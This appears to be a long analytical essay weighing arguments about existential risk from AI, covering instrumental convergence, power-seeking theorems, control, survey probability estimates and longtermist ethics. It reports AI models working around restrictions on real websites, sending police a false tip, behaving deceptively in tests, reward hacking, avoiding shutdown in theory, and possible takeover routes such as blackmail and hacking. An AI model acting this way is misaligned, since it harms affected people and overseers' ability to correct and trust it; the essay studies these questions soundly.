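AI systems could develop unintended goals because of how companies make them, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). Developers do not write a system's goals into it. They start with billions of random numbers, called weights, which an automated process adjusts until the system gives better answers. This selects for good behaviour without directly choosing the motives behind it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the process to evolution, which favoured human ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food. Humans later invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI system trained to win people's approval might, if it became powerful enough, drug them so that they expressed happiness.

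In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that training can go wrong in this way. One program, rewarded for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head so it could not see any. Another learned to open chests with keys, but when keys were plentiful, it ignored the chests and collected keys. But he argues that slightly wrong goals are not enough for a catastrophe. A system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. To be willing to disempower humanity, a system would have to care far too little about people, or so much about something else that nothing could outweigh it.

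Thorstad expects broader training to make such extreme errors less likely. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours to test treatments. When Thorstad proposed this to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, it refused on moral grounds. Collier similarly notes that AI systems learn from human writing and that their failures so far, such as flattering users, have not come from particularly alien motives.

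The tumour test is weak evidence, however, because GPT-4o was an old model by June 2026, when Thorstad's paper appeared, and it only had to answer a question. MIRI points out that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values. A better test is to observe what a system does when a rule hinders its task.

Two events in the autumn of 2026 provide evidence of this kind. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (Fortune, October 2026) describes how a small version of Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The police criticised Anthropic for taking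 two months to detect and report this. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

OpenAI shelved its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) quotes OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

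Both cases support the premise that AI may have unintended goals, at least in a mild form. Claude's habit of getting around obstacles is a small example of the persistence that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, and the OpenAI case shows that a newer model does not always behave better. Neither company reported an attempt to gain power over people, and OpenAI found the problem in testing before release. A model that could recognise such tests and behave well until they ended would be more dangerous, but this case cannot show whether OpenAI would catch one.

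### Whether AI would seek power

The premise about power rests on an idea called instrumental convergence. Different goals often call for the same means, such as money, resources and not being switched off. Thorstad separates three claims that writers often run together:

- **Goal realisation:** some things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
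- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they would pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Only the claim of catastrophic goal pursuit supports the argument for existential risk, and it doesn't follow from the other two claims. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He wants his monthly salary, but that doesn't mean he wants to rule the world.

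Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, which several later theorems build on. They model an agent that moves between states and receives a reward in each. In slightly simplified notation, they define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

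Here V\*(s) is the total reward the agent can collect from s onwards if it acts as well as possible, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now. The formula subtracts R(s) because power concerns the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have.

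"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if one state offers all the options of another and more, it has at least as much power under most ways of assigning rewards to states. Keeping options open therefore tends to be the best policy. Being shut down removes every option, so most reward-maximising agents would avoid it. Suppose an agent could end up in any of ten states, one of which is "off", and each state is randomly assigned a different reward. "Off" has a one in ten chance of getting the highest reward. Otherwise, the agent does better by staying on.

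Thorstad objects that this result concerns avoiding shutdown, not disempowering humanity. Turner and colleagues conjecture that such agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but offer little argument for it. By power they mean only being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be harmless, such as saving the whales. Thorstad also cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

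Thorstad then describes how designers could make the problem disappear by replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. With 91 dream states and 9 others, the highest reward falls in Dreamland 91% of the time, so by the same reasoning most agents would go there. If this works, the danger is easy to fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead see that all the dreams are much the same, counting states was a poor way to predict its behaviour.

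We also learn little about an agent's actual rewards by counting the possible ones. Thorstad could help an old woman across the road, or rob, blackmail or murder her. Three of these four options are crimes, but that does not give him a 75% chance of committing one, and listing more crimes would not raise the chance. His upbringing gave him particular values, and training might do the same for AI.

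These are good objections to the theorem, but they matter less to the case made by Yudkowsky and Soares, which does not depend on it. MIRI argues that completing long, difficult tasks requires a system that keeps finding ways around obstacles. Stockfish, a chess program, captures pieces whenever doing so helps it win. A system that pursued a real-world goal just as relentlessly would treat an attempt to switch it off as another obstacle. Thorstad's scruples stop him from behaving like this, but they are human values, and the premise about goals concerns whether AI will share them. The premise about power is probably best understood as a conditional. If an AI system had ambitious long-term goals and little concern for people, it would have a reason to seek power, but instrumental convergence alone cannot show how many systems will be like that.

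### Whether people could keep control

MIRI describes a superintelligence as, at minimum, like a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed, doing about 200 years of thinking every week. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AI could act in the physical world by paying, persuading or blackmailing people, or by breaking into the computers that run infrastructure. Raising money may not be hard, since an AI with an account on the social network X asked for funds to rent a server and now holds more than $50 million in donated cryptocurrency.

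AI can already break into well-protected networks under test conditions. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, that both OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The network had no deliberately planted weakness, and the models did original security research to get in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. No model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

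The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Testers had also told them to attack. The result shows that AI has one of the skills it would need to escape human control, and that this skill improved very quickly. It does not show that a model would use the skill unprompted, survive once people started looking for it, or be able to kill anyone.

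Collier and the book's defenders disagree mainly about whether the loss of control requires a sudden jump in AI's ability. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humanity gets only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, because a failure would leave nobody to try again. Collier replies that if AI improves gradually, people can learn from weaker systems that misbehave and get caught. She thinks the book's near-certainty makes sense only if superintelligence will be so different from earlier AI that those lessons are useless. Yudkowsky denies that his argument depends on a fast takeoff.

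*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of the book, agrees with him. In the book's story of an AI takeover, the system cannot improve itself much, and the AI Frontiers summary describes its ability as that of a "moderately genius human". Its advantages are that it can copy itself, think fast and work without rest. In the discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Collier withdrew her claim that the book assumes a classic intelligence explosion. She still saw a jump in the story, because the system acquires a new way of thinking overnight and its makers' safeguards fail. She also doubted that intelligence alone would be enough to take over the world. Biologists had told her that the weapons in such stories would need many rounds of slow experiments. She thinks the argument without a jump might be plausible but cannot show that everyone will die.

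The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to stay in control of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare it to electricity, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous. In their view, however intelligent AI is, it has power only if people give it access to money, machines or decisions. They argue that a system that took instructions literally enough to cause a disaster would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones, and that companies can restrict what each system may do, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs.

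Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified in *A Guide to Understanding AI as Normal Technology* (September 2025) that "normal" does not mean unimportant or predictable. Two months later they published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress. The two groups agreed that a strong form of general AI would not be a normal technology if someone built and deployed it in the near future. Part of their disagreement is therefore about whether such systems will arrive soon.

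The comparison with electricity seems more convincing for hospitals and power stations than for AI companies. Anthropic, for example, already lets AI do a growing share of its research with only high-level supervision. If people lose control of AI, this may well happen first inside such a company, however slowly everyone else adopts the technology. The website incidents also show that restrictions can fail, although the harm was small and Anthropic could still cut off access.

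### Whether the loss would be permanent

Extinction is permanent, and MIRI gives several reasons to expect it if a misaligned superintelligence gained control. The superintelligence could use the land, energy and materials that people need to live. It could kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence with different goals. Its factories could also overheat the planet, even if it did not intend to harm anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to people destroying orangutans' forests because they want the land.

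Some critics reply that AI might benefit from keeping people around. They cite the economic law of comparative advantage, which holds that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading with someone less able. MIRI answers that this fails when replacing the weaker party is more profitable than trading with it, as happened when cars replaced horses.

People might also lose power without dying out. Thorstad cites the philosopher Adam Bales, who distinguishes several kinds of disempowerment and argues that many could fall well short of an existential catastrophe. Suppose AI systems ran most companies and ministries, and people lived long, comfortable lives but could no longer vote them out. On Greaves's definition, this would be an existential catastrophe only if it destroyed a large enough share of the future's expected value. The loss of power might also be temporary, because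 rival AI systems could come into conflict and give people a chance to regain control.

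## Whether the probability estimates are too speculative to act on

People who fear an existential catastrophe often estimate its probability, and the published figures range from below 1% to above 90%. Critics who call these figures speculative may mean that there are no past cases to count, that an estimate depends on a long chain of assumptions, that nobody can test it, or that the people who supplied it were a biased sample. These objections apply to some estimates much more than to others, because the estimates measure different things.

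### What the estimates measure

In 2003 the British astronomer Martin Rees gave our present civilisation no better than an even chance of surviving the century. In an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risks, participants gave a median estimate of 19% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. Ord's estimate of one in six followed in 2020. These figures describe different events, so their apparent fall over time is not good evidence of a trend. Rees's estimate would cover a collapse from which people later recovered, which the other two would exclude. Ord's would also count a permanent world dictatorship, which falls outside the Oxford survey's question about extinction. In 2012 Bostrom described 10–20% as fairly typical among people who had examined the total risk this century, and warned that all such figures relied heavily on subjective judgement.

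Surveys of AI researchers usually cover only the risk from AI. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high estimates.

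A later survey did not ask for probabilities. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers that 4,260 researchers gave in June and July 2024. When asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk and another 4% named alignment and control, while 11% named malicious use. O'Donovan and colleagues think that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they could see the future, and hides how unsure they are. Their result is consistent with the 5% median, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

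The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, has tried to get more careful estimates by rewarding accuracy. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a tournament that ran from June to October 2022, in which experts on various dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future, were asked to try to persuade one another. The institute also runs a regular panel, and its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's estimates from May and June 2026, which depend on how fast AI progresses.

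In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. The 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk from AI between September and November 2025. "Catastrophic" harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy.

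| Who gave the estimate | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rees, 2003 | Present civilisation does not survive | 2100 | At least 50% |
| Oxford conference, 2008 | Human extinction from any cause | 2100 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from any cause | About 2120 | 1 in 6 |
| Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction from any cause | 2100 | Experts 6%, superforecasters 1% |
| Tournament, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | AI experts 3%, superforecasters 0.38% |
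| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | No date | 5% |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute panel, 2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | 2100 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues, 2025 | Catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% |

The last figure is the mean of the experts' answers, and the other group figures are medians. It has the nearest deadline and is one of the highest probabilities, but it is for by far the mildest disaster. A million deaths would be about one person in 8,000, and $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing harm on this scale by 2030 if governments and companies took no further precautions. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a combined probability,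 and they expect the risks to be correlated, so it would be wrong to treat the 18 risks as independent and conclude that at least one such disaster is 85% likely. For comparison, they cite forecasting tournaments that gave chances of only 0.01–0.35% by 2030 for disasters that kill around 800 million people.

The tournament's estimates also differed widely between groups. Saeri and colleagues give its estimate for extinction from AI as roughly 3%, but that is the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' figure was about an eighth of that.

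### No past cases to count

GiveWell can count malaria deaths, but there are no past human extinctions from which to estimate a probability. There is data on some of the steps that could lead to a disaster. For instance, the FBI received reports of nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025, about twice as much as in 2022. There is much less evidence about misaligned AI or AI that concentrates power, and Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed more about such risks.

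Bostrom replies that a risk may be large even if it is hard to quantify. Someone who ignores a danger because nobody can calculate its probability is in effect treating the probability as zero, which is a very confident estimate. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to disregard the subject until there is more data. But it doesn't support any particular number, and ignorance is no more evidence of danger than of safety. A high estimate has to rest on an argument about how the disaster would happen.

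A record of accurate forecasts might substitute for a record of disasters by showing whose judgement to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that by mid-2025 events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, on topics such as AI benchmarks, renewable energy and bioweapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall.

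Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance by then, and experts 8.6%. This weakens the argument that the superforecasters' lower estimates of extinction risk deserve more trust because superforecasters have a better record. It doesn't show that the experts' higher estimates are right, because predicting that AI will be good at mathematics is very different from predicting that it will kill everyone. The institute found no clear link between how accurate people were on the short-term questions and how much existential risk they expected.

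### Long chains of assumptions

The argument about AI in the previous section has five premises, and its conclusion follows only if all of them are true. Suppose someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones hold. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%. At 50% per premise it is about 3%, and at 20% about 1 in 3,000. Two people who differ moderately about every premise can therefore reach estimates for the conclusion that are a hundred or a thousand times apart.

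Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can make an estimate too low as well as too high, though critics often cite the method as a reason to distrust high estimates. If AI already exceeds human ability and has the wrong goals, a loss of control is more likely than it seems today, and people who forget to assume those conditions will make the later probabilities too small. The product also covers only one route to disaster. A group could use AI to engineer a pathogen that kills billions without any AI system seeking power.

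Optimistic arguments about AI also rely on chains of assumptions, so a general distrust of long arguments should apply to them too. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed the reasoning about AI in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include many well-known researchers and company heads. Pessimistic conclusions rested on an average of 5.85 premises, and optimistic ones on 5.47. Yann LeCun, for example, argued on the podcast that people would have AI assistants at least as clever as any AI that tried to manipulate them, that these assistants would filter out the manipulation, and that breakthroughs would spread too fast for anyone to gain a lasting lead.

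### Claims that nobody can test

No one can score a forecast for 2100 until then, and no one would be alive to score a correct forecast of human extinction. Humanity's survival would not show that a 3% estimate of extinction risk was wrong, since an event with a 3% probability usually doesn't happen.

Forecasters partly avoid this problem by asking about smaller and nearer events. On the Forecasting Research Institute panel, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters put it at 70% and the public at 35%. Both experts and superforecasters also gave even odds that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off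 foreign nationals' access to two of its models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. Such exact questions have clear answers, but answering them well is only indirect evidence of good judgement about extinction.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who study how societies assess new technology, think much of the academic literature makes the problem worse. They searched two large databases in September 2024, found 233 entries on AI and existential risk, and ended up with 81 peer-reviewed papers that met their criteria. Calculations of probabilities and dates were very common in these papers, and the results varied enormously. According to one paper, AI agents built on language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. According to another, AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest. Bareis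 and colleagues argue that such numbers make authors look like experts on the future and have an "aura of perceived objectivity" that a careful description in words would lack.

Bareis and colleagues also found that almost none of the papers discussed what an uncontrollable AI would depend on, such as chips, data centres, investment and political conditions. This is a serious omission because those conditions, unlike a forecast for 2100, can be checked now. More recent work fills part of this gap. For example, Chan and colleagues examine how a shortage of computing power could stop a software intelligence explosion. The review also leaves out books such as *The Precipice*, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that critics of the idea seem to publish mostly outside the two databases they searched. Above all, a risk isn't necessarily small just because many authors argue for it badly.

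Milton Mueller, who has studied information technology policy for four decades, objects that technical experts are poor at placing AI in its social and historical context. According to a summary by Georgia Tech, where he works, Mueller concludes in a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Cyber Policy* that society shapes how far AI can go, and that the right policy depends on how AI is used. He also noticed that participants in the debate could not agree on what artificial general intelligence is.

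If Mueller is right that the risk depends on what people do, no single number can describe it. A warning might even prevent the disaster and then look mistaken. Forecasters can allow for this by stating their assumptions. The 21.5% that Saeri and colleagues report for dangerous capabilities falls to 12% if governments and companies take practical, affordable precautions. The experts evidently agreed with Mueller that policy makes a large difference, but still thought the remaining risk was high.

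### From "if" to "then"

In 2007 the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised a habit in writing about the ethics of nanotechnology. Authors would suppose that some remarkable technology might become possible, then demand a response in the same sentence, as though the technology were on its way. Bareis and colleagues quote his description of this as a "radical foreshortening of the conditional". An example about AI would be "If a machine could outwit all of humanity, then we must decide now how to restrain it."

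People can also drop the condition when they repeat an estimate. The panel's 10% chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity applies only if AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Someone who gives this a one in three chance and expects slow progress otherwise should put the overall risk at a little under 5%, about half the figure in a headline such as "Experts see a 10% risk".

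The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008 that speculation was not the real problem. She argued that if ethicists avoided every speculative scenario, scientists would have to proceed without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects could never begin. She thought ethicists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, even if it is neither already here nor the most likely to arrive.

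Roache is right that a rule against speculation would be too strict. The useful time to discuss a ban on mirror bacteria, for example, is before anyone has made them. But her reply doesn't answer Nordmann's main point, because deciding which speculative problem most deserves attention requires some idea of how likely each one is. His objection is strongest against writers who describe a danger and then ignore its probability, and weaker against an estimate that states its conditions, even if the number is rough.

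### Who is asked

People who think AI might destroy humanity are more likely than others to study the question, attend events about it and answer surveys on it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey that put a version of the 2023 question to an audience at Harvard University. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% range, about ten times the AI researchers' median. The figure may be high partly because the audience had chosen to attend a discussion of the subject, but changes in the wording and two years of progress in AI may also have raised it.

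The Delphi study has a milder form of the same problem. Some of its experts nominated themselves through a public form. Experts rated the severity of risks only in areas where they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people judged each risk. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer may be more worried than others. They also note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

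Of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey, 2,778 took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined because of how the survey framed its questions. If others declined for the same reason, the published median is too high. The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, which had the more reassuring result, had an even lower response rate. They invited 99,516 people and analysed answers from about 4% of them, so the views of the other 96% are unknown.

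Evidence of bias is a reason to trust a survey less, but it doesn't reveal the true probability. Specialists in infectious disease probably worry more about pandemics than most people, partly because worried people choose that career and partly because specialists know more about the subject. The same could be true of AI specialists. Superforecasters are a useful check because their reputation comes from accuracy on many subjects. They are not simply complacent about AI, since they gave the smaller harm event a higher probability than the experts did, but they were far less worried than the experts about extinction.

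### When the analysis itself may be wrong

A very low estimate can be misleading too. Bostrom, drawing on a 2010 paper by Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, argues that when a calculated risk is tiny, most of the real risk may come from the chance that the calculation is wrong.

Suppose physicists analyse a new experiment and put the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. There is a one in a thousand chance that their analysis contains a serious flaw, and if it does, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is

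P(disaster) = (0.999 × 0.000000001) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million. That is a thousand times the physicists' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw. Such flaws do occur, as the physicists behind the Castle Bravo test discovered.

The possibility that an analysis is mistaken limits how much it can reassure us, but it cannot make a harmless act dangerous. Someone who claimed that whistling on a Tuesday will destroy the world could answer every objection by saying that it might contain a mistake. But the overall probability also depends on how likely the disaster is if the objection is mistaken, which is roughly what a sensible person would have believed without the objection. For whistling, that probability is negligible, because people have whistled on countless Tuesdays. The overall probability is a weighted average of the probability if the analysis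 is sound and the probability if it is flawed, so it can never be higher than both.

The weak point is the probability of disaster assumed if the analysis is flawed. Humanity's long survival keeps that number low for natural disasters, but for a new technology the choice of number can determine the result. If the physicists' critic assumes a one in ten chance of disaster, instead of one in a thousand, when the analysis is flawed, the total rises to one in ten thousand. The critic has to justify that choice, for example with a known way the experiment could go wrong.

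Alarming analyses can also be flawed. Suppose someone would put the chance of extinction from AI at 90% if MIRI's argument is sound and at 2% otherwise. Their overall estimate should be 46% if they think the argument is 50% likely to have a serious flaw, and about 11% if they think a flaw is 90% likely. Allowing for flaws therefore lowers an estimate of 90%, although it raises an estimate of one in a billion. It makes less difference to most published estimates for AI, which are between about 0.1% and 20%.

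### Where evidence would help

Koçak and colleagues found some evidence that disputes over existential risk come mainly from differing forecasts and beliefs about causes. Their study, first released in December 2025 and revised in September 2026, used several language models to sort the podcast guests' premises into current facts, forecasts, definitions, causal claims and value judgements. They found 209 conclusions about existential risk and compared more than 9,000 pairs of opposing arguments. The conclusions flatly contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs, compared with 37% in the debate about jobs.

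This is encouraging, because evidence can change forecasts more easily than values. But the study's podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be the ones that persuaded them. The models also had to infer premises that speakers left unstated, including more than 40% of the value judgements.

The study compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks people cannot control superintelligence indefinitely. Both think extinction would be unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast its abilities will grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Researchers can gather evidence on both questions. They can measure how quickly AI improves, and they can record whether companies catch dangerous behaviour before release, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, and whether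 catching it gets harder as models become more capable.

But LeCun and Yampolskiy also seem to apply different standards of evidence. LeCun argues from precedent that people have developed countermeasures to new technologies throughout history. Yampolskiy argues that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single error for a century or more, and that no method of checking software can guarantee this. Ten more years without a disaster would support LeCun's view but probably wouldn't persuade Yampolskiy, because he wants a guarantee and no safe period can provide one. LeCun expects people to correct errors as they arise, as they have with other machines, so a proof that perfect checking is impossible probably wouldn't change his mind. More data will not settle whether an untried technology must be proved safe or whether its critics must first show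 that it is dangerous.

An earlier project suggests that agreement will come slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes how 22 people with opposing views spent weeks discussing why they disagreed. The concerned group's median estimate for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was about 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. Neither group changed its estimate much. They also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best they found was whether AI would be able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they could expect the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

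The two groups' estimates were much closer for the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being in that time. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon such harm might come. A government that waits for them to agree about this century will probably wait well beyond 2030. Some precautions, such as testing powerful models before release, impose a small enough burden that they may be worth taking at either group's estimate. A permanent ban on superintelligence would be much harder to justify at 0.12% than at 20%.

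## The argument from the size of the future

In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Each is worse than the one before. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit argued that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would believe the opposite. Civilisation began only a few thousand years ago, and Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If a day represented all the history humanity might have, everything so far would take up a fraction of a second.

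A simple count of deaths gives the opposite ranking. With today's population, a war that kills 99% of people kills 7.92 billion, and a war that kills everyone kills only 80 million more. But those 80 million survivors could have descendants. If there would have been 10^16 of them, going from 99% killed to 100% loses over a million times as many lives as going from peace to 99%.

Parfit's comparison suggests an argument for putting existential risk first, with four premises:

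1. If humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, the future could contain a vast number of good lives.
2. The value of lives adds up, and a life counts for the same whenever someone lives it and whether or not that person would exist anyway.
3. People should choose the option with the highest expected value, even when that value depends on a very small probability.
4. How good the future is depends chiefly on whether humanity avoids an existential catastrophe.

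The argument also works only if we can lower the risk and if later centuries are safe enough for humanity to reach that future. The next section examines these conditions.

### Bostrom's sums

Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the number of lives at stake is 10^16. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or 10^−8, therefore has an expected value of 10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8, or a hundred million lives.

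His larger example starts from 10^52 lives of ordinary length, most of them in computers. He gives this number only a 1% chance of being right, and then supposes that someone cuts the risk by one billionth of one billionth of a percentage point, which is 10^−20. That is roughly the chance that a fair coin will land heads 66 times in a row. The expected value is

10^52 × 10^−2 × 10^−20 = 10^30 lives

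Bostrom's paper gives a smaller answer of a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. His own inputs produce a figure ten billion times larger. Either number is far greater than the number of lives a malaria charity could save, so even an error this large does not change his conclusion. The argument therefore depends much more on its premises than on its arithmetic.

Bostrom calls his assumptions about value a simplified version of one important class of moral theories, and he does not try to show that they are correct.

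### Lives that may never begin

Many people think an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. On this "person-affecting" view, a war that kills everyone is terrible for the 8 billion people who die, but nobody suffers the loss of the 10^16 later lives, because the people who would have lived them never exist. Parfit's ranking then reverses. There is still a strong reason to prevent extinction, discussed in a later section, but it does not depend on the size of the future.

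The view has trouble with ordinary long-term decisions. Suppose a government buries nuclear waste cheaply, and the waste leaks 300 years later. The choice of policy also affects who takes which job and who meets whom, so after three centuries nobody alive would have existed under a safer policy. The leak shortens these people's lives, but if their lives are worth living, the cheap policy was worse for nobody. Most people still think it was wrong. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

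One repair is to care how well off future people are, whoever they turn out to be, but not how many of them there are. On this view, the leak is wrong but an empty future is not a loss. But nearly everyone thinks it is bad to create someone who will only suffer. If miserable lives count against a future and happy lives never count in its favour, any large future will be worse than none, because it is bound to contain some miserable lives. A person-affecting theorist has to block that conclusion without accepting that happy lives make a future better.

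Adding up value has its own awkward result, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. Ten billion people with a well-being of 100 each have a total of one trillion. Ten trillion people with a well-being of 1 each, whose lives are barely worth living, have a total of ten trillion, so by simple addition their world is better.

Judging a world by its average well-being avoids this and also makes the size of the future much less important. Survival would be good if later people were better off than earlier ones, but it would matter little whether there were 10^13 of them or 10^52. However, the average view has the strange implication that whether it is good to have a child today depends on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, since their lives help set the average that the child would raise or lower. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) describes this as a classic objection.

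### Later lives and bad lives

Some people would count later lives for less. Governments often discount future benefits, partly because later generations will probably be richer and partly because something may stop the benefits from arriving. Neither reason shows that a happy life is worth less in itself because it comes later. If the life itself does lose value with time, the sum shrinks greatly. In a steady population of a billion people who each live for a century, ten million new lives begin each year. At a discount of 1% a year, an endless future of such lives is worth 10 million ÷ 0.01, or a billion lives today, which is less than the 8 billion people already alive.

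The same rate makes one death now worse than 20,000 deaths in a thousand years. A ruler in the year 1026 who followed it would have let a modern town of 20,000 people die to save one contemporary. Few people would defend that, which is why many philosophers reject this kind of discounting even though it would defeat the argument.

Another challenge concerns the word "good" in the first premise. Suppose survival has a 99% chance of leading to a future worth +1 and a 1% chance of leading to one worth −1. The expected value of survival is then 0.98. Someone who gives suffering a hundred times as much weight as happiness will instead calculate 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, and so rank extinction, at 0, slightly above survival.

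MacAskill and Assadi describe a more extreme case in *Beyond Existential Risk*. A utopia ten times larger does not seem ten times better, but a hell ten times larger is plausibly ten times worse. This suggests that value has an upper limit but no lower limit. Suppose a happy civilisation around one star comes close to the upper limit. People could reach roughly 10^22 star systems, and if someone devoted all of them to producing suffering, the result would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the utopia was good. Even a 1 in 10^22 chance of that would make humanity's survival bad on balance. MacAskill and Assadi present this as a difficulty for anyone who puts an upper limit on value, and do not themselves favour extinction.

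People who worry most about suffering need not rely on such a close calculation. Preventing the worst futures is worthwhile whether or not survival is good on balance, so they have a reason to work on trajectory changes, such as protecting conscious machines from cruelty.

### Pascal's mugger

Expected value works well for ordinary risks, but it can lead to bizarre choices when the probabilities are tiny and the stakes enormous. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined a stranger who threatens to kill an astronomical number of people unless you hand over a little money.

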